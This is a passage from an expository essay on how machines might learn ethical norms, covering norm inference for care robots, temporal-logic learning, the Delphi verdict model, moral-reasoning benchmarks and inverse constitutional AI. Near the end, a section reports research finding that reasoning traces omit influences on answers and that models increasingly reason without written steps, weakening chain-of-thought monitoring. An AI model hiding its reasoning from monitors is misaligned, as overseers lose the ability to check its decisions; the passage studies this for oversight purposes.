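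Kasenberg and colleagues explain the failure by saying that the state doesn't contain the person's current preference, but this isn't quite right, because the state does contain the robot's last action. Using only the current state, a robot can follow the rule "obey any signal, and otherwise do what you did last time". Once the first signal has arrived, this rule satisfies the norm perfectly. A reward of 1 for every step that follows the rule would teach the robot this rule.

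The learner couldn't find such a reward because it attached a value only to each of the six states, not to the actions taken in them. The signals arrive at random whatever the robot does, so under any reward based only on these states, the best policy is either always to give care or never to give it. Either policy is wrong about half the time once the person has given a signal. The experiment therefore demonstrates a limit of the chosen form of reward. Without the record of the last action, the general argument would apply and no reward on the current step would work.

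Kasenberg and colleagues did not test norm inference on the consent task because they expected it to take a long time to find such a complex norm. They instead tested the opposite situation, in which the demonstrator follows a reward and no norm exists. They gave each cell of a 4-by-4 grid a random reward, recorded an agent that maximised its reward, inferred norms from the recordings and had a second agent follow those norms. Over 50 trials, the second agent often earned nearly as much reward as the first.

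The paper presents the comparison as a wager in which norm inference is the better bet. If the demonstrator follows a norm, inverse reinforcement learning may be unable to represent it, but if the demonstrator follows a reward, norm inference still does fairly well. The grid results support the claim about rewards. But for norm inference to be the better choice when the demonstrator follows a norm, it must also find norms like consent in a reasonable time, and the paper gives no evidence that it can.

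### Two objections

Designers could add the person's last answer to the state only if they already knew that it mattered. Kasenberg and colleagues argue that designers usually don't know in advance which parts of the past will matter, and that knowing this is "virtually equivalent to knowing the norm". Recording the entire past wouldn't solve this, because the robot would never be in the same state twice and could not apply what it had learned. A program that worked out what to remember as it learned would already be doing norm inference.

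If consent is the robot's only duty that depends on earlier events, the objection is right and the designers should add the field. For norms that nobody has written down yet, the reply is mostly right. Designers who list consent signals among the propositions already suspect that consent matters, but they may not know how long it lasts. Consent to a wash covers the whole wash, but consent to one injection doesn't cover the next. Adding a field for the last answer would fix how long consent lasts in advance.

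The other objection is that people have to choose the propositions. Kasenberg and colleagues largely concede this. They point out that inverse reinforcement learning usually needs hand-picked features too, and suggest that neural networks might one day find propositions in raw sensor data, though these might be less readable. The objection still holds for now. A resident who stiffens and turns away may well have withdrawn her consent, but a robot with no proposition for that will detect only that she said nothing.

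### The wider case against rewards alone

Arnold and colleagues were responding to a proposal by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark that inverse reinforcement learning could help align AI with human values. Besides their point about memory, they also argue that people judge an action by the agent's intentions and reasons, by the norms in force and by what the agent would have done in other circumstances. One carer may respond to a patient's pain by calling a nurse and another by holding the patient's hand. Both are following the same norm, but a reward that reproduces what each carer did doesn't explain why they did it.

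Arnold and colleagues also warn about learning from bad examples. In their imaginary shop, a trinket costs $30 and is worth $60 to the agent, and a caught thief loses 100 points. Buying the trinket earns 30. If the thief keeps the trinket even when caught, stealing it earns 60 − 100p, where p is the chance of being caught. Stealing therefore earns more than buying whenever p is below 0.3, and a program that learns from agents who act on this will learn to steal. They accept that any method that learns by observation has this problem. Norm inference could just as easily learn "always leave without paying", although people could at least read that formula and delete it.

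They recommend a hybrid in which the robot stores its norms as explicit logic and maximises reward only among the actions that best satisfy those norms. The robot could learn the norms from behaviour or from spoken instructions.

### How large a problem recent methods can handle

Designers can sometimes state a temporal rule directly instead of having a machine learn it. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes systems that translate structured or ordinary English into formulas, which would be easier than learning for a norm as familiar as consent. Learning is more useful when people follow a norm that they can't easily state.

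One promising approach is to learn directly which differences in history matter. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) does this with reward machines, automata that track progress through a task and give rewards along the way. If an expert acts differently in the same state after two different histories, the automaton must distinguish those histories. For example, if a carer helps during one silence but not during another, and the current state is the same both times, the carer must be responding to something that happened earlier. The program looks for the smallest automaton that distinguishes all such pairs of histories.

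Shehab and colleagues prove that this recovers a machine equivalent to the true one if the program is given the expert's action probabilities after every history up to a set length, which is the number of world states times the square of the number of automaton states. For a robot that patrols four rooms with 16 cells, the length is 16 × 4² = 256 steps, though six were enough in practice and the main calculation took under a second. The largest example had 60 states. However, the program needs these probabilities, and Shehab and colleagues leave learning from a limited set of recordings to future work.

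That method still needs hand-chosen propositions. A follow-up, *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), learns them along with the automaton. In a small warehouse, the program distinguished the pickup, drop-off and dangerous cells from the expert's movements alone. This partly answers the remaining objection, but only on 4-by-4 grids. The patrol task took about an hour even with a method that requests only the most informative histories. A person would also still have to work out what each group of cells means.

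*ILCL* handles more realistic robots, whose states consist of up to 22 continuous measurements, and learns from 20 to 100 demonstrations per task. In one task, the true rule was to always avoid red areas, and to avoid blue areas until reaching a green one. The learned formula was very similar, and robots that followed it broke the true rule in 1.3% of runs. But it bans red areas only until the robot reaches a green one, so a robot that starts in a green area could go anywhere. In another task, robots had to insert a peg into holes tilted far more steeply than those in the demonstrations, and 63.3% of runs broke the true rule, mostly by small amounts. The researchers also gave the learner the features that the true rules used.

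Researchers have learned simpler rules from real recordings. In *EvoPlan*, Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026) learned 17 "always" clauses from logs of robots that people had steered along pavements, including one to stay at least 0.48 metres from obstacles. They also learned rules from driving logs, including one to stop at red lights, and these rules reduced a driving program's collisions from 14 to 4 in a simulated benchmark. But the clauses they report restrict each moment separately, so a penalty based only on the current step could express them too.

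The largest searches rely on verdicts. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, have a teacher label whole sequences as acceptable or not. The program finds two formulas that fit every label so far, constructs a sequence on which they disagree and asks about it. One of their norms requires a robot to deliver each object before picking up another:

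- G (pickup → X (¬pickup U deliver))

If the program's current guess is the formula "always pick up, then later deliver", it might ask about a robot that picks up twice and then delivers once. The teacher would reject this behavior, which would rule out the guess. The program found the correct norm after 16 labels and one hint in words, or 20 labels without the hint. Across 36 target formulas, with up to 5.1 million candidates, it needed fewer than seven questions on average after ten initial labels, although the teacher was also a program.

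The delivery norm has seven symbols by Roy and Huang's count, and the consent norm has 14. But the consent norm has two halves, one for giving care and one for withholding it, and each has seven symbols. A teacher who judged the two duties separately could probably teach both in this way, if someone had already supplied the propositions.

Mistakes in the recordings make even short norms difficult to learn. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) let their program try small corrections to each recording. The true rule for an air conditioner was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the cooling must be on at the next step. The program took between 7 and 73 seconds with only three propositions. In three of four tests, it learned that whenever the cooling is on, the room is occupied, which Fahim and colleagues acknowledge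 reverses the relationship. The same mistake with consent would turn "if she consents, give care" into "give care only if she consents". A care robot needs both rules, because the first forbids neglect and the second forbids forcing care on someone.

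## Models trained to predict moral verdicts

Most of the methods described so far need someone to decide in advance which duties, features or propositions the machine can take into account. A verdict model doesn't need such a list, because its neural network turns a description in ordinary words, such as "reminding a confused patient to take her pills", directly into a judgement, such as "it's good".

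The best-known verdict model is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the public sent it more than four million queries. The team later published a shorter journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025).

### From labelled situations to a verdict

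Training starts with a language model that has already learned to fill in missing words in a huge amount of text. Delphi's starting model has 11 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, and was also trained on common-sense questions because moral judgements often depend on ordinary facts. For example, a person has to know what electricity does to tell that it is wrong to ask a child to touch a socket with a coin.

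The developers then fine-tune the model, continuing its training on a narrower set of examples. Each example pairs a described situation with a person's judgement of it, and nobody has to supply a reason for the judgement. Suppose the situation is "mowing the lawn late at night", the label is "it's rude", and the model gives that answer a probability of 0.6. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability, here −ln 0.6 = 0.51. Training adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty. If the probability rises to 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.11. After many such adjustments, the model usually gives the labels that people chose, and the developers hope it will also give sensible answers for situations nobody has labelled.

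Delphi's training examples come from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements that the team assembled from four earlier datasets of situations labelled by online workers. Delphi learned to classify each situation as positive, negative or a matter of discretion, and to add a short comment.

The figure of 1.7 million overstates how many judgements people made, because the team generated extra examples automatically from existing ones. For example, a program used "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to produce "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and labelled the new version as a statement to disagree with.

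The ETHICS dataset, one of the four sources, was an early test of whether language models could predict moral judgements. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released it in 2020, with questions on justice, duties, virtues, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. Delphi's training used only short scenarios from the commonsense part. When Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi 100 further examples from each part, it ranked pairs of outcomes correctly 85% of the time on utilitarianism but scored 30% on virtues. The virtues score understates Delphi's accuracy on single answers, because each point requires five related answers to be right. A model that got 78% of single answers right, with independent errors, would score 0.78⁵, or 29%.

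### What 92.8% accuracy means

On examples held back from training, Delphi was 92.8% accurate, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, which had no special training for the task. Jiang and colleagues describe this as agreement with the workers' labels, though the caption of their chart suggests instead that people rated 1,000 of Delphi's answers. Either way, the figure measures agreement with online workers. Those who labelled the training data were mostly educated, white and American, and a model could score well by copying any prejudice they shared.

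Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy when trained on only a thousandth of its examples, compared with 93.2% when trained on all of them. The underlying language model probably already contained most of what Delphi needed to predict the verdicts, and the first examples mainly taught it how to answer.

The harder test is whether a verdict changes when it should and stays the same when it should. The team wrote 259 situations with added context, and the context moved Delphi's verdicts in the same direction as people's every time. But other queries gave much worse results:

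| Situation | Delphi's answer |
|---|---|
| Killing a bear | wrong |
| Killing a bear to save a child | okay |
| Killing a bear to please a child | wrong |
| Practising drums at 12:15 pm | okay |
| Practising drums at 12:30 pm | rude |
| Torturing a cat in secret | cruel |
| Torturing a cat if others don't see it | okay |
| Performing genocide | wrong |
| Performing genocide if it creates jobs | okay |

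The three answers about bears are impressive because nobody wrote a rule about when a good purpose excuses killing an animal. The answer about genocide and jobs shows the drawback of having no rule. Jiang and colleagues observe that adding harmless words usually found with good actions can reverse the verdict on a terrible one. The two descriptions of torturing a cat mean nearly the same thing, but nothing in the training forces the answers to agree.

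The researchers also combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to agree with 1.3% of them. The failure rate was highest, at 6%, for groups defined by wealth or class. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" reduced the overall rate to 0.2%. Some of the failures may therefore reflect the ambiguity of "have the right", since many poor people can't exercise rights they ought to have.

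### Adding moral rules

More training data helped somewhat. The team took about 78,000 queries from the public website, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and had workers correct the answers. A version also trained on these corrected answers failed on 0.7% of the human-rights statements.

Another version, Delphi-Hybrid, combines the network's verdicts with explicit moral rules. A program splits the situation into parts, rewords it and collects Delphi's verdict on each part and rewording. It then adds verdicts from rules such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain", which are based on ten principles by the philosopher Bernard Gert. Where verdicts contradict each other, the program searches for the set with the highest score. A set's score is the sum of its verdicts' weights, plus 1 for each contradiction it avoids.

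Suppose Delphi's verdict on "performing genocide if it creates jobs" is "okay", with a weight of 3. Its verdict on "performing genocide" is negative, and so are three verdicts from the rules. These four have a weight of 1 each, and each contradicts the first one. The options are:

- keep everything: 3 + 4 + 0 = 7
- keep only the "okay": 3 + 0 + 4 = 7
- keep only the four negative verdicts: 0 + 4 + 4 = 8

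The program drops the "okay" and calls the act wrong. But with only three negative verdicts, all the options would tie at 6. Delphi's verdict on a rewording of the whole situation also has a weight of 3, so one rewording that repeated the mistake would reverse the result, by 14 to 12. Jiang and colleagues call the network of verdicts a "moral constraint graph", but a rule against killing only adds weight to one side, and Delphi's mistakes can outweigh it.

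The hybrid's accuracy was 3.7% higher on difficult queries from the public and 2% lower on ordinary examples. Its main advantage is that a person can see which verdicts the program kept and which it dropped. The team chose Gert's principles as a demonstration and says other rules could replace them.

### A survey or a judge

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object to the idea of a model like Delphi. Its developers call it descriptive, meaning that it reports what people believe about right and wrong. But someone who asks about an action and is told "it's wrong" has received a moral judgement. Talat and colleagues argue that a model that produces such judgements can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms.

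They also argue that averaging people's judgements is the wrong method for ethics. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that the average of many guesses at an ox's weight was very close to its actual weight. This worked because the ox had a weight that anyone could check on a scale, but moral questions have no such check, and a majority can share a prejudice. In parts of Europe most people hold hostile views about Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could learn those views. Moral opinion has also improved through argument, as when people came to reject slavery, but nobody can argue with a trained model or hold it responsible for an answer.

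Some of the data isn't about morality. Delphi's answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is sensible health advice, but drinking it isn't unethical.

In the revised preprint, Jiang and colleagues reply that describing moral opinions doesn't mean endorsing them. The World Values Survey has reported people's moral views since 1981 without telling anyone to adopt them, and they say Delphi's answers can be read the same way. They reject the use of Delphi as a moral authority. They also deny that contradictory judgements make a bad starting point, since reflective equilibrium begins with conflicting judgements and tries to resolve them.

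They are right about contradictions, but Delphi skips the step that resolves them. It produces no principles, and it learns from whoever took the labelling job instead of from Rawls's carefully selected judges.

The comparison with a survey is weaker because a survey's results identify who was asked and give percentages. If 60% of workers call an action acceptable and 40% call it wrong, a verdict model that gives its most probable answer outputs only "it's okay". The training method could in principle produce a descriptive answer, such as "about 60% of these American workers would accept this", because the network already computes probabilities.

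The researchers used Delphi for more than description. In one experiment, a program wrote several possible next sentences for a story and used Delphi's scores to choose one. Human raters found the resulting stories kinder and fairer. This may be a good use of the model, but the program treats the workers' average opinion as a norm.

### Who judges the model's reasoning

Few of these problems depend on fine-tuning a separate model for ethics. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, point out that ordinary chatbot training was enough to produce some moral reasoning. Researchers can now ask a model to explain its view of a dilemma and then grade the explanation. The results depend heavily on who grades and what they look for.

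*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with a single expert, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an advice column in The New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

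"Correct" here means correct in the raters' opinion. Scientific American reports that the researchers recruited the raters online, so the study shows that GPT-4o's advice appeals to the public, not that it is better. Good writing may explain part of that appeal, as *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues about an earlier experiment in which people compared GPT-4's moral explanations with those of university students.

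Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, asked raters more specific questions, such as which of two answers better identified the morally important features of a situation. In their first experiment, six language models and members of the public responded to 12 published dilemmas, and 590 people compared the answers. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any question, even though the researchers had picked the best human answer to each dilemma. GPT-4o had the largest reported lead in identifying important features, but it was modest, corresponding to raters choosing its answer about 58% of the time.

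Published dilemmas make this task easy because their writers have already left out most of what doesn't matter. A model can infer from the phrase "reminding a confused patient" that the confusion is important. For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new scenarios that buried the important facts among irrelevant ones, and added professional philosophers to the comparison. Several models now did significantly worse than humans at finding the features that mattered. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better, but a care robot's log will look more like the new scenarios than the published dilemmas.

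### Grading against philosophers' rubrics

The largest test with expert standards is *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Its 53 experts, 64% of them with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, and a second expert reviewed each dilemma's list. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful). For the patient who refuses her antibiotic, a list might give +3 for recognising that she could die and −3 for recommending that the nurse hide the drug in her food.

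A language model then checks which criteria an answer meets. In a test on 100 dilemmas, it agreed reasonably well but far from perfectly with human experts, with a score of about 76 out of 100 on a standard measure.

The researchers mainly graded the models' reasoning traces, the text that a model generates before its answer. On average, the traces satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. (The article's text gives 41.5% for the second figure, which doesn't match its table.) Skill at mathematics and programming didn't predict the scores.

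The models may reason better than their traces suggest. Commercial models' traces were usually summaries, which can omit steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces had the lowest score for weighing considerations, at 27%. But when Zhu and Lazar graded the full answers of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with an overall score of 75.

The experts' own answers didn't score very highly either. In a check on 30 dilemmas, six experts wrote careful answers of about 500 words, which averaged 0.53. The article describes a scale from 0 to 1, but its formula runs from −1 to 1, so the average could mean that the answers satisfied either about half or about three quarters of the weighted criteria. A model that misses a third of the weighted criteria does better than these experts if the correct figure is half, and somewhat worse if it is three quarters.

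Another group of experts argued for the opposite conclusions and averaged almost the same score, 0.55. The researchers wanted this result, because they chose dilemmas on which reasonable people can disagree. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the model's conclusion is right.

Zhu and Lazar think the test underrates the models for another reason. The philosophers had to list what a good answer should contain, while the models simply had to answer. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write the lists as well, those of three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the experts' points. They also found that 44% of the criteria broke the benchmark's own instructions by being too specific. After they had these rewritten, the average score for full answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3:

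| Model | Original criteria | Rewritten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B (a small model) | 69.7 | 89.0 |

Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that even small models can identify and weigh moral considerations. But the rewriting may have removed what made the criteria difficult. Language models proposed the changes, reviewed them and graded the answers, and on the new criteria a small model scores almost as high as much larger ones. The experiment is good evidence that the models can identify which considerations matter, but weaker evidence about how well they weigh them. Zhu and Lazar concede that this kind of grading can't test whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning before it.

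### Written principles with sample cases

Commercial developers now combine written principles with examples. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model generates criticisms of its own answers based on written principles, rewrites the answers and then trains on the new versions. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, illustrates many of its principles with sample requests and contrasts good answers with bad ones. Like past opinions for engineers, the samples show what an abstract phrase requires in a particular situation. This meets part of Talat and colleagues' objection, since the public can read the principles and argue with them. But the trained model is still a neural network, and it may have learned something other than the written principles. To find out, researchers have to test its behaviour or try to extract the principles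 it follows.

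## Reading what has been learned

Suppose a care robot calls a doctor about a patient who has refused an antibiotic, and the nurse in charge thinks the robot should have left the patient alone. How much the nurse can find out by looking inside the robot depends on what it learned.

### What a reviewer can see

If the robot uses MedEthEx's clauses, as EthEl did, the nurse can see which clause applied. The record might list differentials of (4, 4, −2), which satisfy the clause about harm to a patient whose refusal is not fully autonomous. But the first 4 doesn't show how anyone decided that the harm was severe, or how likely it was. Anderson and Anderson deliberately leave this out of the principle. They treat time and probability as "meta-features", which affect a feature's value and belong in other parts of the system. The nurse would have to look there to check the 4.

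With GenEth's graph, a reviewer can trace a clause to the verdicts that support it, but can't always tell from them why the clause includes a particular condition. For example, the driving clause that the clear-lane case satisfies also sets a minimum for harm, although harm plays no part in that case. A reviewer can find out why the condition is there by deleting it and checking which rejected cases the clause then covers.

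Reward weights are readable only if the features are. A weight of −970.59 on "ghost eaten" is easy to interpret, but the same weight on the 37th output of a neural network would be meaningless to a reader. Learned constraints also vary in readability. A list of forbidden rooms is easy to read. If the constraint is a neural network, someone could colour a floor plan by its feasibility scores, but they couldn't draw such a picture for a robot whose state consists of 22 measurements.

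The Pac-Man orchestrator shows which policy is in control, and its reasons for switching are fairly clear. It predicts each policy's payoff from a constant and the distance to the nearest scared ghost, so four learned numbers explain its choices, apart from some deliberate randomness. Those numbers don't explain why the policy in control makes a particular move, such as turning left, and Noothigattu and colleagues concede that the policies themselves may not be directly interpretable. In this game a reviewer could still examine how a policy scores moves, because it uses a weighted sum of features such as the distance to the nearest dot, but that wouldn't be possible with a policy stored in a large neural network.

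A temporal formula is easy to misread, even though it reads like a rule. The consent norm, for example, is false for a resident who never withdraws her consent, though it looks correct at first. The proposition "consentWithdrawn" also doesn't show how the robot detects a withdrawal, much as the 4 doesn't show how someone assessed the harm.

A verdict model such as Delphi outputs only its answers. The nurse can ask it about more situations, but she can't look up the rule behind those answers, if there is one.

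### Copying a model into rules

Rule extraction is one way to get a readable description of such a model. A researcher runs the model on many situations, records its answers, and trains a readable program, such as a small decision tree, to reproduce them. The tree learns from the model's answers rather than people's verdicts because its purpose is to describe the model, including its mistakes.

The tree's fidelity is the share of situations in which it agrees with the model. Suppose a model that answers "acceptable" or "wrong" agrees with ethicists in 900 of 1,000 situations, and the tree extracted from it agrees with the model in 950. In each of the other 50, the tree either corrects an error by the model or introduces a new one, so it agrees with the ethicists in between 850 and 950 situations.

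A rule with 95% fidelity may still leave out what a reviewer most needs to know. For example, the rule "killing people is wrong" would probably match nearly all of Delphi's answers about killing people, but not its answer that genocide is okay if it creates jobs. Someone who read only the rule would think Delphi was safer than it is.

More detailed rules are more faithful to the policy they describe but harder to read. For a robot with ten yes-or-no perceptions, a table of 1,024 rows can exactly reproduce any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation, but nobody could keep the whole table in mind.

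Noothigattu and colleagues mention Linear Model U-trees, in which a tree learns by watching a neural network play. The method was substantially better than five others at imitating the network's estimates of how good each action was. That comparison alone doesn't show how often the tree and the network would act differently. They also mention that writing the policy in a small, high-level programming language avoids this problem, because the reviewer then reads the same program that the robot runs.

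### From judgements back to principles

The other way starts from the judgements. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses Constitutional AI, which starts from written principles. It takes pairs of chatbot answers, with a record of which answer people preferred in each pair, and searches for a short list of principles that would lead a language model to make the same choices. Formally, the goal is to find the list of at most n principles that maximises agreement, the percentage of pairs in which the model picks the answer people preferred.

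The search has five steps:

1. Propose. A language model sees one pair and the preferred answer, and suggests rules of ten words or fewer that might explain the choice. It repeats this for every pair.
2. Group. Another model converts each rule into a list of numbers, so that rules with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard clustering method then sorts them into groups.
3. Thin out. The program keeps one rule from each group, chosen at random.
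4. Test. A language model applies each remaining rule to every pair, and answers that it favours the first answer, favours the second or isn't relevant.
5. Filter. The program drops rules that don't help and rules that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the others by right answers minus wrong ones and keeps the top n, usually five.

Here is how the last two steps might go for 100 pairs of advice about patients, with invented numbers:

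| Candidate rule: choose the advice that … | Right | Wrong | Not relevant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| respects a lucid refusal | 30 | 10 | 60 | keep, +20 |
| mentions the risk of a missed dose | 48 | 32 | 20 | keep, +16 |
| sounds confident | 20 | 25 | 55 | drop, −5 |
| doesn't hide medicine in food | 6 | 0 | 94 | drop, too rare |

The last rule is never wrong, but the program drops it because it matters in only 6 pairs. This default makes sense for describing people's general taste in chatbot answers, but it seems dangerous for ethics because the most serious prohibitions may concern things that hardly ever come up. A designer would probably have to lower the minimum number of pairs and collect more examples of rare cases.

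To test the finished list, a language model receives it along with the pairs and makes its own choices. Findeis and colleagues compared these choices with those of a model that had no list and simply picked the better answer:

| People's choices | Agreement with a list | Agreement without a list |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tastes in pets, colours and ice cream | 87% | 38% |
| Truthful, helpful and polite answers | 92% | 100% |
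| The same choices reversed | 84% | 0% |
| Real people's choices between chatbot answers | 68% | 73% |
| The same choices reversed | 66% | 27% |

The figures are averages over six runs. The first three rows use GPT-3.5 Turbo and the same 30 pairs that produced the lists, so they only show that the method can work. The last two use GPT-4o and 65 new pairs. When the researchers picked rules at random instead of testing the candidates, agreement in the last row fell from 66% to 41%.

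Reading the list can reveal mistakes, such as an apparent slip in the article itself. Findeis and colleagues give one of their invented preferences as "prefer green over blue", but the best list for that data has two rules in favour of blue, and it matched 29 of the 30 choices. If the choices in the ten colour pairs had favoured green, a model that followed those rules would have got most of those pairs wrong, so the data must have favoured blue.

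### Why different lists fit equally well

Suppose ethicists judge 40 cases. In the 20 where they want the robot to call a doctor, the patient is both confused and in serious danger. In the other 20, the patient is neither. "Call the doctor if the patient is confused" fits all 40 verdicts, and so does "call the doctor if the patient is in serious danger". The two rules lead to opposite verdicts for a lucid man whose religion forbids the antibiotic that would save him, and the 40 cases don't show which rule the ethicists were following.

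Findeis and colleagues call this the Rashomon effect, a term from the statistician Leo Breiman. They stress that a list can fit people's choices well without showing what those people were thinking, and warn that someone could pick whichever list supports a prejudice about a group. Adding cases where the rival rules give different answers would help, but only if someone has thought of those rules.

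The published lists show how much two explanations can differ. On real people's choices, the best of the six runs matched 47 of 65 pairs, with a list whose first rule was to choose the answer that "includes redundant information". The worst run matched 41, with a list that favoured a neutral tone and correct spelling. The two lists share only one rule. Each run had its own random set of test pairs, so the six-pair gap may be luck.

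The result for the rule about redundant information was probably luck. In a larger test on all 648 pairs from the same dataset, a nearly identical rule was relevant to about 47 pairs and right in only 21 of them, although a smaller model did the judging. The rule is strangely worded because one of the two prompts in the first step tells the model that the aim was to find bad answers, and asks for a bad trait.

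Many lists also work because the language model fills in what they leave out. GPT-4o agreed with real people slightly more often with no list at all, so the empty list is one of the best explanations of that data. Moral verdicts would have the same problem, because a model that already shares most of the ethicists' views will reconstruct their verdicts from almost any sensible list. High agreement is good evidence for a list only if the model agrees much less often without it.

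Even then, the list may not work the way it appears to. On the reversed choices, the lists raised agreement from 27% to 66%, but taking the opposite of GPT-4o's usual answer gave 72%. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few rules in favour of bad answers can push the model into an "opposite persona", which then picks the worse answer even where no rule applies. If so, the list mostly works by getting the model to reverse its usual choices, and a reader who took the five rules literally would misunderstand what the model was doing.

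Different models also make different choices when given the same list. With one list for the reversed data, GPT-4o matched 70% of choices, while Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku matched 59% and 60%. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may follow such lists more closely. MedEthEx's clauses don't have this problem because they are numerical comparisons, such as whether 4 is at least 1, which every computer evaluates the same way.

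I think inverse constitutional AI is more useful as a warning system than as an explanation.

In a test on over 7,000 choices by people from many countries, the rule "choose the answer that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 97% of the pairs of answers and matched people's choices in 58% of those. Perhaps nobody followed the rule consciously, but a model trained on the data could learn it. If ethicists' verdicts supported a similar rule, the designers would want to know before training a robot on them.

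### A model's own reasons

Both methods are still needed even though modern language models can explain their decisions. If the nurse asks why the robot called the doctor, it will give her a fluent answer. Many models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. But neither text is a record of the computation that produced the decision. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) found that reasoning traces often leave out information that influenced the answer.

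Models also have less and less need to write out their working. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes.

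Mathematics problems are only a rough guide to moral ones. Still, a nurse can decide what to do about a refused tablet in much less than 40 minutes, so a model can probably reach its verdict without writing out its reasoning and write the reasons afterwards.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* argued that this difficulty is reassuring, because a model that can't control its written reasoning will find it hard to hide things from a reader. By November, however, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had found that as models get better at predicting text, they also get better at reasoning without written steps, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase their control over what they write. The researchers expect chains of thought to become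 a poorer guide as models become more intelligent.

Stated reasons are still useful as hypotheses to test. If the model's stated reason for calling the doctor is that the patient was confused, the nurse can give it the same case with a lucid patient. If the model still calls the doctor, the patient's confusion wasn't necessary for the decision. If it doesn't, this one test supports the stated reason, but only for this case.

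### Reading, tracing and editing

Hand-written rules aren't perfectly transparent either. The word "severe" in a hospital protocol depends on an unstated judgement, just as a 4 does, and the developers of the smart-home program missed a fatal flaw in about a dozen lines. But a reviewer can ask a rule's author what a condition is for, and can change it without retraining anything.

| Output | What people can read | What they can trace it to | What they can edit |
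|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | every condition, though some words are vague | the author, and any protocol behind the rule | any rule, directly |
| Learned clauses | every minimum, but not how someone assessed the scores | the judged cases that each clause covers | a minimum, or a verdict before learning again |
| Reward weights | the weights, if the features have clear names | the demonstrations as a whole | a weight, before training the policy again |
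| Constraint network | a map of forbidden states, in simple settings | the demonstrations as a whole | the training data, or a separate rule on top |
| Two policies and a switch | which policy is in control | each policy's reward | the balance between the two, before training the switch again |
| Temporal formula | the whole rule, with some practice | the recordings that obey or break it | any part of the formula |
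| Verdict model | only its answers | rarely any particular example | the training data, with possible side effects |
| Extracted rules | every rule, but the model may not follow it | the model's answers | the rules, which leaves the model unchanged |
| Reconstructed principles | every principle, in ordinary words | the choices that each principle gets right or wrong | any principle, but a language model still has to interpret it |

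## Verifying a learned principle and a hand-written one

A nurse can read MedEthEx's four clauses in a minute, but she can't easily tell whether they ever contradict one another. Verification can settle such questions because it covers every case, including those no reader thinks of.

In *Specifying Agent Ethics*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) divide the properties worth proving about an ethical machine into those about whether it applies its rules correctly and those about whether the rules are right. Developers test the second kind by deciding what the machine should do in a particular scenario and checking that it does so. Both kinds come from work on hand-written rules, but Dennis and Fisher think they should ideally apply to learned rules too.

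### Does the machine follow its rules?

One of their robots shares a room with a person and several objects, some of them dangerous. If the person seems to be heading for danger, a planner suggests places where the robot could step in the way. A program called the governor ranks these suggestions by Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. A robot may not injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. The laws come from science fiction and have obvious shortcomings, and the researchers used them only as an ethical code for testing.

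They verified the governor by model checking, which checks a logical property against every possible run of a program, as defined by a model. An ordinary test only checks the program's results on some inputs.

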